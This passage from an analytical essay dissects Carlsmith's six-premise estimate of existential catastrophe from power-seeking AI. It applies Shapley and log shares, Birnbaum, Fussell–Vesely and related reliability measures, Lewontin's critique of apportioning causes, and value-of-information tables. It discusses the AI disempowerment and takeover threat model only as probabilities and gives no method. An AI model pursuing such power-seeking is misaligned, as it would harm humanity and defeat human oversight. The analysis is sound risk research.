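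The tie breaks when we add the same number of points to each premise. The product of the other five premises is 12.8%, so adding ten points to Alignment difficulty raises the estimate by about 1.3 points. Less probable premises have a larger effect because the product of the others excludes their own small factor. But the differences are modest. A point on Catastrophe adds about 42% as much as a point on Alignment difficulty, whereas its Shapley share from a start of 100% is only about a fifteenth as large. This is because the Shapley value also depends on how much doubt there is about a premise, and there is very little about Catastrophe.

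Taking a premise for granted produces the widest spread. It multiplies the estimate by 2.5 for the premises at 40%, by 1.54 for those at 65%, by 1.25 for Incentives and by 1.05 for Catastrophe. The log shares match this meaning exactly, since they are proportional to the logarithms of these factors. The probability-scale shares rank the premises in the same order, but they also include cases where we take some of the other premises for granted in their average.

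So the claim that Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment drive Carlsmith's estimate is true under the last two meanings of "drive" and false under the first two.

### A large share is easy to read backwards

Disempowerment's 30% is a share of the 94.86 percentage points between Carlsmith's estimate and certainty, so it measures how much this premise lowers the estimate. If a newspaper reported that Disempowerment accounts for 30% of Carlsmith's estimate, most readers would wrongly take this to mean that 30% of the danger comes from that premise.

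A premise's share can fall when a forecaster judges the premise more likely. If Carlsmith raised his probability for Disempowerment from 40% to 80%, his overall estimate would double to 10.3%, but the premise's share would fall from 29.5% to 10.4% on the probability scale and from 30.9% to 9.8% on the log scale.

Suppose six locked doors stand between a burglar and a safe. If we start from a world with no locks and divide up the credit for keeping the money secure, the door with the best lock gets the largest share. It would clearly be wrong to call that door the main cause of burglary, but people could easily make the same mistake with a list of shares headed "what drives AI risk".

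A large share can reflect greater worry about a premise if the starting estimate is lower than the final one. For example, moving from the superforecasters' numbers to Carlsmith's gives Disempowerment 64% of the rise. He thinks this step is eight times as likely as they do, so its share measures his extra worry. Disempowerment therefore ranks first (or ties for first) in both divisions, in this one because Carlsmith finds it much more likely than the superforecasters do, and in the other because he finds it fairly unlikely.

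### How engineers rank components

Reliability engineers distinguish two kinds of importance. In *Importance Measures*, Naseri (2025) calls a component risk-significant if its failure contributes a lot to the risk, and safety-significant if it does a lot to prevent the accident. Engineers have several formulas for measuring them, and the results depend on how the components fit together.

A series system works only if every component works, while a parallel system, such as a set of backup pumps, fails only if every component fails. A product of premises can be treated as either. If a true premise counts as a working component, the six premises form a series system that "works" when the catastrophe happens. It is more natural to count the catastrophe as the failure, in which case the premises describe six safeguards in parallel. The 40% for Disempowerment is then the probability that the fifth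 safeguard fails, given that the first four have failed.

The oldest measure described in Rausand's *Component Importance* is Z. W. Birnbaum's, from 1969. It is the rate at which a system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes, with the others held fixed. In Carlsmith's estimate, a premise's Birnbaum importance is the product of the other five premises' probabilities, which is the quantity behind the ten-point test. The measure is highest for the weakest component in a series system and for the strongest in a parallel system. Under both rules, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment rank highest, because a premise that is unlikely to be true is both a weak link in the path to catastrophe and a strong safeguard against it.

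The other measures depend on which description we choose. The table gives values for premises at 40%, 65%, 80% and 95%, in that order.

| Measure | What it asks | Premises as a series system | Premises as safeguards in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | How many times likelier does system failure become if this component has failed? | 1.05 for all | 2.5, 1.54, 1.25, 1.05 |
| Risk reduction worth | How many times less likely does it become if this component can't fail? | 1.09, 1.03, 1.01, 1.00 | Infinite for all |
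| Criticality importance | If the system has failed, how likely is it that repairing only this component would restore it? | 8.1%, 2.9%, 1.4%, 0.3% | 100% for all |
| Fussell–Vesely | If the system has failed, how likely is it that this component belongs to a group whose failure was enough to cause that? | 63%, 37%, 21%, 5% | 100% for all |

A series system fails if any one component fails, so the Fussell–Vesely measure for a premise is the doubt about it divided by the probability that at least one premise is false. The six premises have four distinct values, and the six values add up to 227% because several premises can be false at once. Scaling them to add up to 100% gives each premise's doubt divided by the sum of the doubts, which is the earlier shortcut for the Shapley shares on the probability scale.

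Criticality importance is much lower because it counts only the cases in which every other premise is true. Engineers rarely see such a large gap. In Naseri's example of two components that work 98% and 96% of the time, the two measures give the more reliable component 32% and 34%, because the components rarely fail together. Carlsmith's premises are much less certain, so often more than one is false and no single premise can be said to have made the conclusion false.

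If we treat the premises as parallel safeguards, a catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes requires all six to fail. The two measures of contribution to an accident therefore give every premise 100%. By the Fussell–Vesely measure, which Naseri uses for risk-significance, no premise contributes more to the danger than any other.

Risk achievement worth does distinguish between the two components, and Naseri uses it to assess safety-significance. If they back each other up, both fail 0.08% of the time. Removing the better one makes failure 50 times as likely, and removing the worse one makes it 25 times as likely. For the premises, removing a safeguard means treating its premise as certain, so the factors are again 2.5, 1.54, 1.25 and 1.05. A premise's log share from a start of 100% is proportional to the logarithm of its risk achievement worth, so in engineering terms it measures how much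 that step protects us.

Most of these borrowed formulas assume independent components. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition can't be used when components share causes of failure. For independent components, the rate at which the system's reliability changes with a component's reliability equals the difference between the system's reliability when that component works and when it doesn't. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions that are equivalent for independent components become different concepts when components are dependent.

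For Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, Birnbaum's measure is 12.8% if we change the probability assigned to the premise and 95% if we learn whether the premise is true. The values for Birnbaum's measure, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth still correctly describe the multiplication. The values in the series column for criticality and Fussell–Vesely would be probabilities of real events only if the premises were independent.

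Engineers also use these measures to decide where they need better numbers. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then spending most of the effort on data for the components that score highest. But Birnbaum's measure captures only how sensitive the product is to a number, and how far that number might be wrong matters just as much. By Rausand's rule, Carlsmith could leave Catastrophe until last, since lowering it from 95% to 85% would only bring his estimate down to 4.6%. Using the superforecasters' median of 40% for the same premise would bring it down to 2.2%.

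### Do causes that multiply have separate contributions?

Each of these measures varies only one component. A Shapley division goes further by splitting the whole change among all six premises. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that such splits make no sense when causes interact to produce a single event.

Suppose two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. He thinks it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and what proportion to water. He was mainly criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment.

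The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related argument in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted as a book chapter in Sober 2010). Sober argues that we can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because physics has one law for each force and measures both forces in the same unit. Genes and environments have no common unit, so it is hard to say, for example, whether switching to another variety of maize is a bigger change than switching to another fertiliser.

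This last point is less of a problem for premises than for genes, because every premise is measured as a probability. But premises interact in the way that worried Lewontin. If we raise Carlsmith's numbers to 100% one at a time, putting each back before raising the next, the six increases in the final estimate add up to 22.5 percentage points. Raising all six together adds 94.86 points. The other 72.4 points, about three quarters of the total, appear only when at least two premises rise together, so they don't belong to any one premise. The Shapley value splits each joint part equally among the premises involved, but nothing in the argument for AI risk makes an equal split more correct than any other.

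Logarithms turn the product into a sum, but a share of that sum depends on a starting point and doesn't show that a conclusion consists of separate pieces. For example, if a rectangle is three metres long and two metres wide, the logarithm of its area is the logarithm of its length plus the logarithm of its width, and the length contributes 61% of this sum. If we measure the same rectangle in centimetres, the length contributes 52%, because the logarithms now compare it with a square centimetre instead of a square metre. Probabilities don't have this particular problem because 100% is the same in any unit, but their log shares are still comparisons with a starting point.

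Lewontin also rejected the usual way around his objection, which is to divide the differences between individuals instead of one individual's height. The result depends on the population. Genes may explain little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population has the same ones. He adds that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation.

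This happens with the forecasters too. Without Thorstad, the eight reviewers' product estimates have a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points. If they all accepted Timelines as certain and kept their other numbers, they would have one less thing to disagree about, but the standard deviation would rise to 20.0 points because the reviewers with the highest estimates would add the most points. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, says that several of Lewontin's observations are correct and still under-appreciated.

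A premise's share doesn't show how much anybody could do about that premise, though people could easily read it that way. That would require data on what each feasible intervention can change. Similarly, genes can account for all the variation in a trait within a population, and yet a simple change of environment might alter the trait completely. Lewontin's example is inborn disorders of metabolism, which can be cured even though they are genetic.

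### Contrastive questions, and shares as summaries

The best reply to Lewontin and Sober is that "Why is this plant taller than that one?" can have an answer even if "How much of this plant's height is due to fertiliser?" does not. If the two plants are of the same variety and had the same water and light, and only the taller one got fertiliser, then the fertiliser explains the whole difference. Likewise, if a critic disputes only Carlsmith's number for Disempowerment, that premise explains the whole difference between the critic's estimate and Carlsmith's.

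Lewontin allows for answers of this kind. He wanted geneticists to study what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the traits that result from each combination of genes and environment. Much of his complaint was that people divide up variation without knowing this table. For a product of premises, we know the whole table. It consists of the 64 products behind the shares, so anyone can look up what a given change does in given circumstances.

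The difficulty returns when two forecasters disagree about several premises, because some of the gap between their estimates comes from the combined effect of several changes. But the table still gives the effect of each change in every set of circumstances, and only the split of the joint effects depends on convention.

An equal split is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the result for a discovery about AI. The shares are averages, so they leave something out, but six shares that add up to the whole gap are much easier to read than 64 products. An equal split also gives two people with the same numbers the same shares, whatever answer they would prefer. Shares therefore seem most useful for summarising a disagreement between two forecasters, where the premises can pull in opposite directions and it is hard to see which of them matter.

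They are less useful for a start from 100%, where a reader can get the ranking from Carlsmith's list without any calculation.

### What would it be useful to learn?

Many people who ask what drives an estimate want to know what to investigate next, which is a question about value of information. McCaslin and colleagues score a question by how far a forecaster expects the answer to move his estimate. An event that would change his mind completely gets a low score if he thinks it almost certainly won't happen. The score therefore combines the size of a possible update with its probability, neither of which is part of a Shapley share.

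Suppose Carlsmith could find out whether his Timelines premise is true. His estimate would have a 65% chance of rising by 2.8 points, to 7.9%, and a 35% chance of falling by 5.1 points, to zero. The average size of the move is 0.65 × 2.8 + 0.35 × 5.1 = 3.6 points. The table gives the same average for longer stretches of the argument.

| He finds out whether these are all true | Chance that they are | Estimate if they are | Average size of the move |
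|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 3.6 points |
| Timelines and Incentives | 52% | 9.9% | 4.9 points |
| The first three premises | 20.8% | 24.7% | 8.1 points |
| The first four premises | 13.5% | 38.0% | 8.9 points |
| The first five premises | 5.4% | 95% | 9.7 points |

(If they aren't all true, the estimate falls to zero, though the broader risk doesn't.)

Adding Alignment difficulty produces the biggest increase in the last column. Disempowerment has the same Shapley share but adds only 0.8 points, because anyone who already knew about the first four premises would have most of the information. Learning about Disempowerment would also come too late to be much use, because a forecaster who knew that humanity had permanently lost power could estimate the risk very well but couldn't act on the estimate.

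Nobody gets a certain answer to any of these questions, and the evidence is more indirect. A safety test might move Alignment difficulty from 40% to 50%, which raises the product to 6.4%. To find the test's value, the forecaster would also need the probability of that result, which Carlsmith's six numbers don't include.

### If Timelines and Incentives are settled

The second row of the table has become more relevant since 2021, because AI systems have improved a great deal and some readers may now take the first two premises as settled. If they keep Carlsmith's other four numbers, they get 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%, almost double his original estimate.

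This update also shows how poorly shares describe what moves an estimate. Timelines and Incentives account for the entire rise, yet both have a share of zero afterwards because nobody doubts them any more. The log shares of Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each go up from 30.9% to 39.6%, although the reader has learned nothing about either premise.

The 9.9% results from an assumption that impressive AI systems alone are not enough to justify. Timelines requires the same affordable systems to have all three APS properties. A high score on a mathematics or programming test is evidence of advanced capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence of agentic planning and strategic awareness.

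Evidence for Incentives also has to be fairly specific. Large investments in AI aren't enough, because the money could go into systems without these properties. But Carlsmith defines incentives broadly. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables. So the premise could be true even if no customer wants an AI system that understands power, as long as the most useful systems have this ability anyway.

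A reader who is less than certain and puts both premises at 95% gets 8.9%, close to the 9.9% that certainty gives. The other four numbers matter more. Carlsmith chose them to cover every way in which APS systems might arrive by 2070, and when he gave Alignment difficulty 40%, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If the systems arrive much sooner, there will be less time for that progress before deployment and more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. A reader who raises Alignment difficulty to 50% for this reason gets 12.4%. One who has seen people respond well to early accidents might instead lower High-impact failures to 50%, which gives 7.6%.
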